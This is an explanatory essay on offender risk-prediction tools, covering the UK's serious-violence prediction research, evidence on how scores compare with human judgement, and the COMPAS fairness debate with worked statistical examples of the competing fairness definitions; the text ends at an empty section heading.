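The British government has also tried making predictions from data about offenders. In 2021 the prime minister asked the Ministry of Justice whether sharing more data between police and probation would improve its estimates of who would commit serious violence. This became known as the Homicide Prediction Project. The Ministry of Justice's *Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) Request* (2023) describes it as a research-only pilot, limited to people with a conviction and a full OASys assessment. Officials wrote that it would not affect any individual and that they had no plans to give its predictions to the police.

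Statewatch, a civil liberties group, obtained the project's documents and published them in April 2025. The documents referred to "future operationalisation". Greater Manchester Police had agreed to share data on 100,000 to 500,000 people, and Statewatch said these included victims, witnesses and missing people as well as suspects. The ministry expected "health markers", such as records of mental illness, addiction and self-harm, to be strong predictors. Statewatch called for the project to be halted immediately, arguing that data from a racist police force would build in bias against Black people and poor communities. Computing's *Government’s 'murder prediction' tool is based on ‘racist’ data* reported that the project had by then been renamed "Sharing Data to Improve Risk Assessment".

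The ministry repeated that this was research and not a working tool, and published the results in December 2025. *Risk of Serious Violence of those already known to the Probation Service* (Setchi, Madgwick and colleagues, 2025) tracked new convictions over nine years among 274,811 people who were on the prison and probation caseload at the start of 2015. Although the project's first name referred to homicide, the study counted any non-sexual offence that caused death or serious harm, apart from a few types such as dangerous driving. This broader outcome was common enough to model, with 4.5% of the men and 1.9% of the women convicted of such an offence.

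The study tested more than 1,500 variables and three kinds of model. The preferred model adds up a separate curve for each factor, so staff can see what drives a score. It performed only slightly better than ordinary logistic regression. About one in five of the men it flagged were later convicted of serious violence. The report gives a figure of one in 15 for women, but it was nearer one in 22 on data the model had not seen.

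Its accuracy for men was 93.5%, but predicting that nobody would offend would have been about 95% accurate. The published figures also imply that it flagged about 4% of the men, including roughly a fifth of those who went on to commit serious violence. Setchi and colleagues point out that supervision may have stopped some of the other flagged men from offending.

The most disputed data added the least. The linked records from Greater Manchester and West Midlands Police covered only about 8% of the group, some 23,000 people, partly because the forces had deleted old files, as the rules require. Adding these records to the full model did not measurably improve it. No health variable was among the 100 most useful for men. Violence in prison was far more informative. Men under 25 who had assaulted staff were four times as likely as the average person in the study to commit serious violence later.

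The researchers left ethnicity out of the model and compared false positive rates across five ethnic groups. They found no clear differences after allowing for how often each group was convicted and for factors such as age. Critics would answer that the conviction rates are themselves part of the problem.

Nobody has used the model on a real case, so the ministry's assurance that this was only research is accurate about the model itself. But Setchi and colleagues recommend adding prison incidents to the official predictors and using the new type of model in the next generation. They also encourage police forces to build their own predictors, preferably only for people who already have a conviction.

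## How well scores predict reoffending, compared with human judgement

Tools that predict reoffending have an easier task than the Ministry of Justice's model of serious violence, because a new offence of any kind is much more common than a killing. In the best-known COMPAS dataset, from Broward County in Florida, police rearrested 48% of the defendants within two years. It is harder to tell whether a score predicts reoffending better than a person would.

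### The usual range of accuracy

Most offender tools have an AUC between about 0.6 and 0.75. *Use of risk assessment instruments to predict violence and antisocial behaviour* (Fazel, Singh and colleagues, 2012) combined 73 samples from 13 countries, totalling 24,847 people. About 24% offended again over an average of four years. The paper covered nine tools, including SARA, a checklist for men who assault their partners. *The predictive performance of criminal risk assessment tools used at sentencing* (Fazel, Burghart and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 11 tools used in sentencing. Its main results come from studies with more than 500 people and no involvement by the tool's developers. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi cite a 2021 review by Desmarais and colleagues of six pretrial tools, including the PSA and COMPAS.

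| Tools | Evidence | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| For violent offending | 2012 review | 0.72 (median) |
| For sexual offending | 2012 review | 0.74 (median) |
| For any offending | 2012 review | 0.66 (median) |
| Six pretrial tools | 2021 review | 0.64 to 0.73 |
| Sentencing tools | 2022 review, 16 large independent studies | 0.57 to 0.75 |
| LSI-R, the most used of the sentencing tools | 2022 review, six of those studies | 0.58 to 0.69 |
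| PCRA, for American federal probation | 2022 review, two of those studies | 0.73 |

*Applying the Rules of Evidence to Expert Testimony About Risk* (Slobogin, 2026) gives much the same range, with AUCs generally above 0.6 but very few above 0.75. The best British model built on police records, at 0.748, would be at the top of this range, and the officers' DASH grades would be below the range.

A tool with an AUC of 0.72 still makes many mistakes. In 2012, Fazel and colleagues counted everyone rated moderate or high risk as flagged. By that definition, the violence tools flagged 92% of the people who went on to offend violently and 64% of those who did not. The median rate of violent offending in the studies they analysed was 32%. At that rate, a tool this accurate flags nearly three-quarters of everyone it assesses.

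In the typical sample, 41% of flagged people offended violently, compared with 9% of those rated low. Officials would have had to detain about two flagged people to prevent one violent offence. They could have released ten people rated low for each one who then offended. A low rating is therefore right more often than a high one, partly because the tools rate so few people low. Fazel and colleagues concluded that the evidence did not support using these tools alone to decide on detention, sentence or release.

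### Why reviewers distrust the evidence

Small studies produce erratic results. AUCs in the 2022 review ranged from 0.42, which is worse than guessing, to 0.82 across all studies, but only from 0.57 to 0.75 in the large independent ones. Small studies and studies by a tool's own developers also tended to report higher AUCs. For Static-99, a tool for predicting sexual reoffending, the highest AUC came from a small study in which the developers took part.

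A large sample does not remove the problem of developers evaluating their own tools. The two OASys studies in the review covered about 289,000 people between them, but the tool's developers carried out both. Fazel and colleagues blame the way this research is funded, since many governments pay developers to evaluate their own product. The same caution applies to the review's example of a better tool, the Oxford calculator OxRec. Its AUC of 0.76 comes from Fazel's own team, which built it.

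Only two of the 36 studies reported calibration, both for Static-99. In one, the tool predicted 1.9 times as many reoffenders as there were, so a judge who relied on its percentages would have overestimated the men's risk of reoffending, whatever the AUC was.

Fazel and colleagues rated 14 of the 16 large independent studies as having a high risk of bias. In ten of the 16, the researchers could search only one American state's records, so someone who moved away and offended elsewhere was counted as not reoffending. Other studies followed people for different lengths of time without adjusting for it, or recorded too few offences. The rating scale was designed for medicine, and the reviewers accept that it may be too strict for research on crime.

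Courts want to know whether a person will commit another crime, but no complete record of crimes exists, so researchers count new arrests, convictions or prison terms instead. One study in the review counted serious arrests over six months, and another counted returns to prison over five years. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi add that recorded crime depends partly on police resources. If two men sell drugs equally often, one on a heavily patrolled street and the other in a quiet suburb, the first will be arrested more often. A tool that counts past arrests will correctly predict that he is more likely to be arrested again, although he commits no more crime. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi put more trust in predictions of missed hearings, because these depend less on policing.

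### Untrained people against COMPAS

A weak tool may still be better than the judgement it replaces. *Clinical versus mechanical prediction* (Grove, Zald and colleagues, 2000) pooled studies of human health and behaviour that compared experts' predictions with those of formulas, as Paul Meehl had done in 1954. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average and did substantially better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the analysis.

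In 2018 Julia Dressel and Hany Farid published a result that seemed to contradict this research. They described 1,000 of the Broward County defendants in a few sentences each, giving age, sex, the current charge and its seriousness, and three counts of earlier offences. They paid 400 people online to read 50 descriptions each and predict whether each defendant would reoffend within two years. Participants learned after each answer whether it was right.

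*Can nonexperts really emulate statistical learning methods?* (Bansak, 2018) shows from Dressel and Farid's data that the average participant was right 62% of the time, with individuals ranging from 38% to 80%. Twenty people judged each defendant, and their majority vote was right 67% of the time. COMPAS was right 65.2% of the time, according to Dartmouth College's *Court Software May Be No More Accurate than Web Survey Takers* (2018), and its difference from the majority vote was not statistically significant. Predicting that nobody would reoffend would have been right 52% of the time.

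The vote and COMPAS agreed on only 69.2% of the defendants. Combined with their accuracy figures, this means that both were wrong about 18% or 19% of the defendants. For the 31% on which they disagreed, exactly one was right, and the prediction depended on whether a court used the software or the crowd, though neither was clearly more accurate overall.

Dressel and Farid then fitted a logistic regression to the same seven facts, and it predicted 66.6% of cases correctly. Chicago Policy Review's *Can an Algorithm Identify Repeat Offenders?* describes a second regression that used only age and the number of earlier convictions and did almost exactly as well as COMPAS. Dressel said that the findings, together with earlier work on fairness, "cast significant doubt on the entire effort of predicting recidivism".

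Equivant, which owns COMPAS, objected to Dressel and Farid's comparison of two facts with the software's 137. In a news article reposted by the AI Incident Database, the company says that the risk score uses only six inputs and that the rest measure a person's needs. Dressel and Farid answered that the number of inputs made no difference to their finding. The objection makes the finding less surprising, because six inputs that mostly reflect age and criminal record should give about the same answer as two. But it doesn't help a court that is paying for the software because it expects better predictions than two facts would give.

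### What the critics found

Holsinger, Lowenkamp and colleagues argued in *A Rejoinder to Dressel and Farid* that the experiment had made the task too easy. Several of them have spent their careers developing risk tools, though none had ties to COMPAS. They said the participants saw only facts known to predict reoffending, whereas a judge has to pick those facts out of a long file. Participants were also told the right answer 50 times, which amounts to training. They added that individual participants, unlike the groups of 20, had done significantly worse than COMPAS. That point matters in court, where one judge usually decides. Their suggestion that participants might have looked up the predictors of crime to earn a $5 bonus is less convincing.

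Bansak looked at calibration, which Dressel and Farid had not fully analysed. Bansak treated the share of the 20 participants who voted yes as the crowd's estimate of the probability of reoffending, and compared it with how often those defendants reoffended. The crowd was overconfident, with too many votes close to unanimous, and statistical models fitted to the same facts were much better calibrated. This comparison is a little unfair to the crowd, because Dressel and Farid had asked for a yes or a no. If 20 people each think a defendant has a 60% chance of reoffending, all 20 will vote yes, and the crowd will seem certain.

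Lin, Jung and colleagues (2020), in *The limits of human predictions of recidivism*, avoided that problem by asking people for probabilities. They recruited 645 participants and repeated the experiment on four sets of cases. They told some participants, chosen at random, the right answer after each prediction, and told all participants how common reoffending was. The table gives the share of correct predictions for the two sets that used COMPAS scores. The last column is calculated from the base rates.

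| Event to predict | Base rate | People with feedback | People without feedback | COMPAS | Predicting "no" for everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any new arrest | 48% | 64% | 62% | 65% | 52% |
| New violent arrest | 11% | 83% | 60% | 89% | 89% |

The first row repeats Dressel and Farid's result, and feedback made little difference to it. In the second row, people did far worse than COMPAS, especially without feedback, because they kept predicting violence that did not happen. These figures show that people overestimate rare events even when they know the base rate. They don't show that COMPAS can pick out the violent defendants, because it only matched a rule that predicts no violence for anyone.

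The better evidence comes from how well people and formulas ranked the cases. In the two of the four sets that used the LSI-R, Lin and colleagues gave some participants only the basic facts and others ten more, on matters such as work, friends and drinking. With only the basic facts, people without feedback generally ranked the cases about as well as the formulas did. The extra facts improved the formulas' rankings but barely improved the people's.

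One of these sets covered 1,954 people on probation, about 9% of whom went back to prison. The half that participants with the fuller descriptions rated riskiest contained 58% of those who went back, compared with the 50% expected in a random half. The riskiest half according to the LSI-R contained 74%, and the riskiest half according to a logistic regression fitted to these cases contained 80%. In the other set, which had only 311 people, the figures in the same order were 57%, 62% and 66%.

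Lin and colleagues think that predicting reoffending is even harder in real courts, because the longer descriptions in their study contained only relevant facts. A judge also hears statements from lawyers and victims, sees how the defendant behaves, and may never learn what happened after the decision. Lin and colleagues suggest that courts could record each judge's estimate and report back the outcome, which should correct the habit of overestimating risk but might not improve how well judges rank defendants by risk. Their result agrees with a 2006 meta-analysis of 41 studies by Ægisdóttir and colleagues, in which formulas were clearly better than clinicians at predicting violence and other crime.

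The disagreement has legal consequences in the United States, where expert evidence must give a court information it could not work out for itself. Some lawyers have used Dressel and Farid's result to argue that risk scores fail this test. Slobogin, a law professor, replies that judges are like Lin's participants who received no feedback, so a valid score should usually help them. The reply is reasonable, but both experiments tested people paid a few dollars to read 50 short descriptions online, not judges.

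### Judges and an algorithm in New York

Jon Kleinberg and co-authors (2018) compared an algorithm with real bail decisions. They chose bail because the law allowed judges to consider only the risk that the defendant would flee or be arrested again. At sentencing, a judge may also want to punish or to deter others, so a harsh sentence does not necessarily mean the judge thought the risk was high.

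The researchers could not observe what jailed defendants would have done if released, so they relied on the random assignment of cases to judges in New York, where some judges released many more defendants than others.

A lenient judge releases 90 of 100 defendants, and 18 of the 90 miss a hearing. A stricter judge releases 80 of 100 similar defendants, and 15 miss a hearing. The algorithm starts with the lenient judge's 90 released defendants, whose outcomes are known, and jails the ten with the highest predicted risk. If six of those ten had missed a hearing, 12 of the remaining 80 did. The algorithm has then jailed as many people as the stricter judge, with 12 missed hearings instead of 15.

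This method cannot show what would have happened if the ten defendants whom even the lenient judge jailed had been released. Kleinberg's team tried a range of assumptions about how such people would have behaved. The more people a policy would release, the more its estimated results depend on these assumptions.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report an estimate that the algorithm could have cut crime by up to 24.7% without jailing more people, or cut the number in jail by up to 41.9% without more crime, while also reducing racial disparities. "Crime" here mostly means missing a hearing, so the 24.7% figure should not be read as a fall in burglaries or assaults.

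Judges in the study released defendants with a 75% predicted risk almost as often as those with a 48% risk. Strict judges jailed extra defendants from all levels of risk, rather than just the next most dangerous. Judges gave too much weight to the current charge, so they tended to release high-risk people accused of minor offences and to treat low-risk people accused of serious ones as dangerous. Manchester police officers similarly gave too much weight to threats. Kleinberg's team also trained a model to imitate the judges, and it reduced crime more than the judges did. The model applied their habits more consistently, without day-to-day distractions.

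### What the simulation leaves out

Kleinberg's team calculated what would have happened if courts had always followed the algorithm. It was never used to decide real cases, and judges often override risk scores. The estimates also depend on what the researchers assume about judges' aims. A judge may hesitate to jail a high-risk defendant who would lose a job or leave children without a carer. The gains held up after the team allowed for employment and marital status, but judges may care about things that aren't recorded in any database.

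Ashesh Rambachan (2024) reanalysed the same New York data with weaker assumptions about what judges want, and estimated that at least 20% of the judges made systematic mistakes in predicting misconduct. Letting the algorithm make only the kinds of decisions in which those mistakes occurred gave better results than leaving every decision to the judges. Results were mixed when the algorithm made every decision, and depended on how much weight a policymaker put on crime and on jail. The evidence for correcting particular errors is therefore stronger than the evidence for replacing judges.

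The New York algorithm was also not one of the tools that courts use. Ben-Michael and colleagues (2025) compared the PSA's recommendations with the decisions of judges who had not seen them. The judges could choose only between release on a signature, a small cash bond and a large one. The PSA made more errors than the judges in predicting new offences and had a higher false positive rate, so following it would have meant requiring cash from more people who did not need it. This is one tool in one setting, but it is a strong reason not to use the New York results to defend a nine-item scale like the PSA.

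A cruder simulation by Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac (2024) suggests a trade-off between imprisonment and reoffending. Virginia courts had a score that recommended keeping some low-risk offenders out of prison. The simulation assumed that each person in prison would have reoffended at the same rate as released people with the same score. On that assumption, always following the recommendation would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending. If judges had imprisoned people because of dangers that the score didn't cover, the true increase in reoffending would be larger.

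### Whether complex models beat short scales

Complex models are rarely much better than simple ones when both use the same few facts. Bansak compared logistic regression with boosted trees, a method Kleinberg's team also used, in which each new decision tree corrects the errors of the earlier ones. The boosted trees were only slightly better calibrated. The complex models of violence from Manchester and the Ministry of Justice were also little or no better than ordinary regression.

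Dyevre and Shahvaroughi call the evidence on machine learning mixed. Their explanation is that these methods gain most when the data contain complicated patterns, as images, sound and text do. Offender tools mostly use a short list of facts, such as age, earlier convictions, pending charges and employment. Risk generally falls with age and rises with earlier convictions and pending charges, in a fairly regular way that a weighted sum mostly captures.

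Better information and weights fitted to the local population seem to matter more than the complexity of the formula. In Lin's experiment, the ten extra facts helped an ordinary logistic regression rank people more accurately. The regression also did better than the LSI-R, probably because Lin's team fitted and tested it on the same population, while the LSI-R's weights came from elsewhere. A probation service could get the benefit of local weights by recalculating its points from its own records, without buying a more complex product.

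On this reasoning, a language model given the nine facts in the PSA can do little better than adding up the points. It could gain more from the written parts of a case, such as police reports and victims' statements, which the point scales don't use. Those documents also contain much of the vivid but irrelevant detail that seems to mislead judges. A fair test would therefore have to compare the model with a simple regression on the same defendants and check whether its probabilities were calibrated.

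## The COMPAS dispute and the conflict between definitions of fairness

Two tools can be equally accurate and still make different mistakes about different groups. In May 2016 ProPublica reported that COMPAS tended to overestimate the risk posed by Black defendants and underestimate the risk posed by white defendants. Statisticians, computer scientists and philosophers then debated what would make a risk score fair.

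### What ProPublica found

*Machine Bias* (Angwin, Larson and colleagues, 2016) compared two arrests in Broward County, Florida. Brisha Borden, an 18-year-old Black woman, and a friend had tried to ride away on a child's bicycle and scooter worth a total of $80. Vernon Prater, a 41-year-old white man, had shoplifted tools worth $86 and had already served five years in prison for armed robbery and attempted armed robbery. COMPAS scored Borden 8 out of 10 (high risk) and Prater 3 (low risk). Two years later, Borden had no new charges, and Prater was serving eight years for stealing electronics from a warehouse.

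Two cases can show that scores were wrong, but not that they were biased. Borden's age probably raised her score considerably. ProPublica found that defendants under 25 were 2.5 times as likely as middle-aged ones to score above "low", after controlling for race, sex and criminal record. The evidence about race comes from county-wide data.

ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes the method. The sheriff's office released the scores of all 18,610 people it assessed in 2013 and 2014. The journalists kept the 11,757 assessed before trial, because the county used COMPAS mainly to decide on release, and looked up their later arrests in public records. They defined recidivism as a new offence that led to a jail booking within two years, leaving out traffic tickets and arrests for missing court. They tested the scores for errors on 7,214 people, treating every score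 above "low" as higher risk. The table gives their results for the two largest groups, with base rates calculated from the same counts.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, rated low | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, rated higher | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, rated low | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, rated higher | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
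| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Higher ratings that were right | 63% | 59% |

Among defendants with no new arrest, COMPAS had rated 45% of Black defendants and 23% of white defendants higher risk. Among those police arrested again, it had rated 28% of Black defendants and 48% of white defendants low risk. The gap in false positive rates remained when ProPublica counted only "high" scores as higher risk, at 16% for Black defendants and 5% for white defendants.

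ProPublica also ran a regression that controlled for age, sex, earlier offences and whether the person reoffended, and found that Black defendants were still 45% more likely to get a higher score. COMPAS does not use race as an input, so the remaining gap must come from facts that the regression left out or that COMPAS measured differently. The regression therefore cannot show whether those facts were legitimate grounds for a higher score.

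### The replies

Northpointe, now called Equivant, looked at the table's last row, which shows that a higher rating was right about equally often for Black and white defendants. The company therefore argued that a score meant the same thing whatever the defendant's race. Equivant's *Response to ProPublica* says the company "unequivocally rejects" the conclusion of racial bias.

Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp (2016), three criminologists without ties to the company, reached the same view in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. They reanalysed ProPublica's data and calculated how many people at each COMPAS risk level were arrested again.

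| COMPAS level | Any new arrest, white | Any new arrest, Black | New violent arrest, white | New violent arrest, Black |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 29% | 35% | 9% | 13% |
| Medium | 53% | 56% | 22% | 27% |
| High | 73% | 75% | 38% | 47% |

The AUC of the COMPAS score was 0.69 for white defendants and 0.70 for Black defendants. Adding race to a regression that already included the score did not significantly improve its predictions. At every risk level, police rearrested a slightly larger share of Black defendants than of white defendants. If the scores were biased by this measure, they understated Black defendants' chance of rearrest.

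Flores and colleagues also made weaker objections. They objected that ProPublica had merged medium and high scores, but when they counted only high scores, the false positive rates were still 14% for Black defendants and 5% for white ones. They also pointed out that the company had developed the scale for people on probation. That is a fair criticism of Broward County, which was using it on people awaiting trial.

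ProPublica responded with a different statistic, the likelihood ratio, which measures how much a higher rating raises the odds of a new arrest. It was 2.23 for white defendants and 1.61 for Black defendants. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* concludes that a white defendant with a higher score is more likely to reoffend than a Black defendant with one. ProPublica's own table contradicts this, with rates of 59% for white defendants and 63% for Black defendants. A higher rating raised the odds more for white defendants because they started from a lower base rate and ended at roughly the same risk as Black defendants.

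### The error in the dataset

Many researchers tested their ideas about fairness on the data ProPublica published. In *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited*, Barenstein (2019) plotted the dates on which the county had scored the defendants and found a mistake. ProPublica's arrest records ended on 1 April 2016, so it could not follow anyone scored after 1 April 2014 for two full years. Of the people scored after that date, the journalists dropped those who had no new arrest but kept 998 who did. Removing the 998 lowers the two-year rearrest rate from 45.1% to 36.2%.

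The mistake barely affects ProPublica's main finding. The false positive rate covers only people without a new arrest, and all 998 had one. Barenstein found that the false negative rate and overall accuracy also hardly changed.

The correction weakens the case for COMPAS more. If the software still missed 37% of those rearrested, only about 52% of its higher ratings would have been right, instead of 61%. Its overall accuracy would be about 66%, compared with 64% for predicting that no one would be rearrested. The experiments that compared COMPAS with untrained people also used Broward County defendants, with a base rate of 48%, so they probably exaggerated how much better COMPAS and the untrained people did than that blanket prediction.

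### Three definitions and one equation

ProPublica and Northpointe agreed on nearly all the numbers but disagreed about which ones matter. Chouldechova (2017) formalized their positions in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. Scores are calibrated by group if, at each score, the same share of every group reoffends. They have predictive parity if a high-risk rating is right equally often in each group. They have error-rate balance if every group has the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate. COMPAS is roughly calibrated for Black and white defendants and has predictive parity at the usual cut-offs, but does not have error-rate balance at any of them.

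Chouldechova showed that this combination is not unique to COMPAS. In a group of *N* people with base rate *p*, FNR is the false negative rate and PPV (positive predictive value) is the share of high-risk ratings that are correct.

1. The number who reoffend is *pN*, and the tool flags *pN* × (1 − FNR) of them.
2. For every correct flag there are (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong ones, so the number of false alarms is *pN* × (1 − FNR) × (1 − PPV)/PPV.
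3. The false positive rate (FPR) is the number of false alarms divided by the number who do not reoffend, (1 − *p*)*N*.

Cancelling *N* gives

FPR = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR).

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR but different base rates, their false positive rates have to differ. This follows from arithmetic, so it holds for every tool and every group. The invented example below has 1,000 people in each group, a PPV of 60% and an FNR of 40%.

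| | Group with 50% base rate | Group with 30% base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 300 |
| Reoffend and flagged | 300 | 180 |
| Everyone flagged | 500 | 300 |
| False alarms | 200 | 120 |
| Do not reoffend | 500 | 700 |
| False positive rate | 40% | 17% |

The tool's flags are equally likely to be correct in both groups, and it misses the same share of reoffenders in each. Yet someone who will not reoffend is more than twice as likely to be flagged in the group with the higher base rate. The tool makes more correct flags in that group, and because the same share of flags is wrong in both groups, it also makes more false ones. Those false flags are spread over fewer people who will not reoffend.

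ProPublica's figures fit the equation. For Black defendants, *p*/(1 − *p*) is 1.06, (1 − PPV)/PPV is 0.59 and 1 − FNR is 0.72, which multiply to a false positive rate of 0.45. The invented example holds the false negative rates equal to isolate the effect of the base rate, but in Broward County both error rates differed between Black and white defendants. A larger share of Black defendants had high scores, so COMPAS flagged a larger share of both those who would reoffend and those who would not.

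A designer who wants equal false positive rates has to give up either equal false negative rates or predictive parity, which means that a higher rating is right equally often for each group. Chouldechova calculated that if a higher rating were right as often for Black defendants as it was for white defendants, cutting the false positive rate for Black defendants to the white level would raise their false negative rate to about 70%, so the software would miss most of those who went on to reoffend. She suggests that it may sometimes be better to give up predictive parity, for example by setting a different cut-off for each group.

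### The impossibility theorem

A tool could also avoid cut-offs altogether and report a probability. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that the conflict remains. They set three conditions:

- In each group, among people given a probability of, say, 30%, 30% reoffend.
- People who reoffend have the same average score in both groups.
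- People who do not reoffend have the same average score in both groups.

No scoring method can meet all three unless prediction is perfect, meaning the tool is certain and right about everyone, or the groups have equal base rates.

A little algebra shows why. Let *x* be the average score of people who do not reoffend and *y* the average score of people who do, and suppose both groups have the same *x* and *y*. In a group with base rate *p*, the average score of everyone is (1 − *p*)*x* + *py*. Calibration requires this average to equal *p*, which gives *p*/(1 − *p*) = *x*/(1 − *y*). The right-hand side is the same for both groups, so their base rates must be the same. If *x* is 0.4 and *y* is 0.6, for instance, the base rate must be 50%. The only exception is perfect prediction, where *x* is 0 and *y* is 1.

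Kleinberg and colleagues also proved an approximate version, in which a tool can nearly meet the three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the groups' base rates are nearly equal. Neither was true in Broward County, where the AUC was about 0.7 and the recorded base rates were 51% and 39%. If the base rates were equal, giving everyone the same score would meet all three conditions, but an informative score still might not.

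The theorem applies to people as well as software. If a judge's own risk estimates are well calibrated, they will on average be higher for non-reoffenders in the group with the higher base rate than for non-reoffenders in the other group. Abolishing the tool would not remove this disparity and would make it harder to measure.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) restates the dispute ten years later and concludes that both sides were right. Each side was right about its own measures, but ProPublica said that COMPAS was biased and Northpointe said that it was not, so it still matters which measure, if any, should be called fairness.

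### The case against comparing error rates

Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, argue that differences in error rates mostly reflect how risk is distributed within each group. Suppose a tool measures everyone's true risk of violence exactly, and a court detains anyone whose risk is at least 25%. That cut-off suits a society willing to detain four people to prevent one violent crime. The table shows two invented groups of 1,000 defendants.

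| True risk | Group A | Group B | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 400 | 800 | Release |
| 30% | 400 | 150 | Detain |
| 50% | 200 | 50 | Detain |

The court knows each person's risk exactly and detains everyone above the same threshold. About 37% of the people it detains in group A would have been violent, and 35% in group B, so the decisions nearly have predictive parity. But the false positive rate is 51% in group A and 15% in group B, because group A has more people above the threshold and most people above it would not have been violent.

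Whether a court holds two groups to the same standard depends on how it treats people close to the cut-off. An error rate averages over everyone, including people far from the cut-off whom any reasonable court would treat the same way. A group's false positive rate can be high because the court uses a lower cut-off for that group, which is discrimination, or because the group has more high-risk people. The rate alone does not distinguish between these explanations. Economists call this the problem of inframarginality.

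Corbett-Davies and Goel add two examples in which a lower false positive rate is no improvement. In the first, a designer discards information about Black defendants, so their scores bunch around the average and fewer reach the cut-off. Using the Broward data on violence, they found that this equalises the false positive rates only when the AUC for Black defendants has dropped from 0.76 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. The court then chooses which Black defendants to detain almost at random. In the second, prosecutors begin to charge many more Black people with minor drug offences. Most of these new defendants have a low risk of violence, and the court releases them. Because they add to the number of Black defendants who would not commit violence, the false positive rate for Black defendants falls, even though the policy has made Black people worse off.

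Their alternative is to estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and then apply one cut-off to everyone. Calibration normally follows from this, but they don't treat it as proof of fairness, because calibrated scores are easy to abuse. A bank that wants to refuse Black customers can score applicants by postcode alone. If Black and white residents of each area default equally often, the scores are calibrated, yet the bank turns down reliable Black borrowers because of where they live.

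As an extreme example based on the Broward figures, a tool that gave every Black defendant a 51% risk and every white defendant a 39% risk would be perfectly calibrated by race. With a cut-off at 45%, it would flag all the Black defendants and none of the white ones. Northpointe's defence is therefore not sufficient by itself, because it would apply equally to this tool.

COMPAS also fails the calibration test when men are compared with women. ProPublica reported that police rearrested 61% of the men rated high risk and 48% of the women rated high risk within two years. Corbett-Davies and Goel found that women with a score of 7 reoffend about as often as men with a score of 5. A court that treats men and women with the same score alike will therefore detain women who are less likely to reoffend than men it releases. Correcting this requires a tool that takes sex into account, as Wisconsin's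 does. The state's supreme court approved this use of sex in the Loomis case. Ignoring group membership can thus make scores less fair.

### Hedden's coins

The philosopher Brian Hedden took the argument further in 2021 with a thought experiment that leaves out crime, police and race. Each person receives a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads and goes into one of two rooms. A predictor reads the labels to forecast who will get heads, and nobody could make a better or more impartial forecast. Hedden compared the rooms using eleven statistical criteria of fairness. *People are not coins* (2022) recounts that the forecast violates all of them except calibration.

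A version with round numbers shows how this happens. Room A has 100 people with coins labelled 0.9 and 100 with coins labelled 0.1. Room B has 100 people with coins labelled 0.6 and 100 with coins labelled 0.4. The predictor predicts heads for any label above 0.5.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate of heads | 50% | 50% |
| False positive rate | 10% | 40% |
| False negative rate | 10% | 40% |
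| "Heads" forecasts that are right | 90% | 60% |

The error rates differ because the coins in room B are harder to predict, and predictive parity fails as well. The impossibility theorem does not explain these failures, since the base rates are equal. Hedden concludes that a perfectly fair forecast can violate these criteria, so they are not necessary for fairness.

*People are not coins* replies that predictions about people are morally different from predictions about coins. A coin's label describes that coin, but a defendant's score describes how other people with similar records behaved, and the designers chose which records to compare. Standards that do not matter for coins may therefore matter when a court judges one person by the behaviour of others.

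Suppose instead that room B holds the same coins as room A, but a clerk has relabelled them. The clerk sorted the coins using a clue that is right five times out of eight, then labelled one pile 0.6 and the other 0.4. The labels are still calibrated, and the table does not change. This time, though, the people in room B have a complaint, because a little more effort would have cut their false positive rate from 40% to 10%. Calibration and error rates cannot distinguish coins that are hard to predict from coins that somebody labelled carelessly.

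Hedden's example therefore refutes the claim that unequal error rates are always unfair. It doesn't show that they are harmless in any actual tool, because courts don't know a defendant's true risk.

### Hellman's defence of error rates

In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), the law professor Deborah Hellman defends error rates as a warning sign of unfairness. She argues that calibration and predictive parity concern what a judge should believe about a person with a given score, while fairness usually concerns what the judge does with that belief. False positives and false negatives reflect the consequences of those decisions, so she proposes comparing the ratio between them in each group. She thinks unequal ratios are a good reason to suspect unfairness but do not by themselves make a tool unfair.

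By ProPublica's count, COMPAS wrongly flagged 805 Black defendants and missed 532 who were rearrested, or about three false alarms for every two misses. For white defendants the numbers were 349 and 461, or about three false alarms for every four misses. A community could reasonably ask why the same software's errors were mostly false alarms for Black defendants and mostly misses for white defendants.

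The equation doesn't prevent a tool with predictive parity from also equalizing Hellman's measure, the ratio of false alarms to missed reoffenders. In the worked example with base rates of 50% and 30%, the tool makes 200 false alarms and misses 200 reoffenders in one group, and makes 120 false alarms and misses 120 in the other. The ratio is one to one in both groups and predictive parity holds, although the false positive rates are 40% and 17%. A designer could in principle satisfy both Northpointe and Hellman if the tool missed the same share of reoffenders in each group.

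Corbett-Davies and Goel have an answer to the point about belief and action, because a single cut-off is a rule about action: the court must treat two people of equal risk the same way. The remaining disagreement is about whom to compare. Corbett-Davies and Goel compare people whose estimated risk is the same when the court decides, while ProPublica compared people with the same later outcome. Among Broward County defendants who did not reoffend within two years, ProPublica found that Black defendants were about twice as likely as white defendants to have received a higher risk rating. A judge cannot know at the time of the decision who will reoffend. But in a group with a high base rate, people who would not reoffend still bear the consequences of other people's offences, which many critics find unjust.

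If the software had less information about Black defendants, it should have ranked them less accurately by risk. The Broward County AUCs of 0.70 and 0.69 for the two groups suggest that it did not. Most of the gap in error rates therefore follows from the gap in recorded rearrests. The equation takes those rearrests as given, so its conclusion depends on whether they measure offending equally well in both groups, which the Broward data cannot show.

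### What separate cut-offs would do

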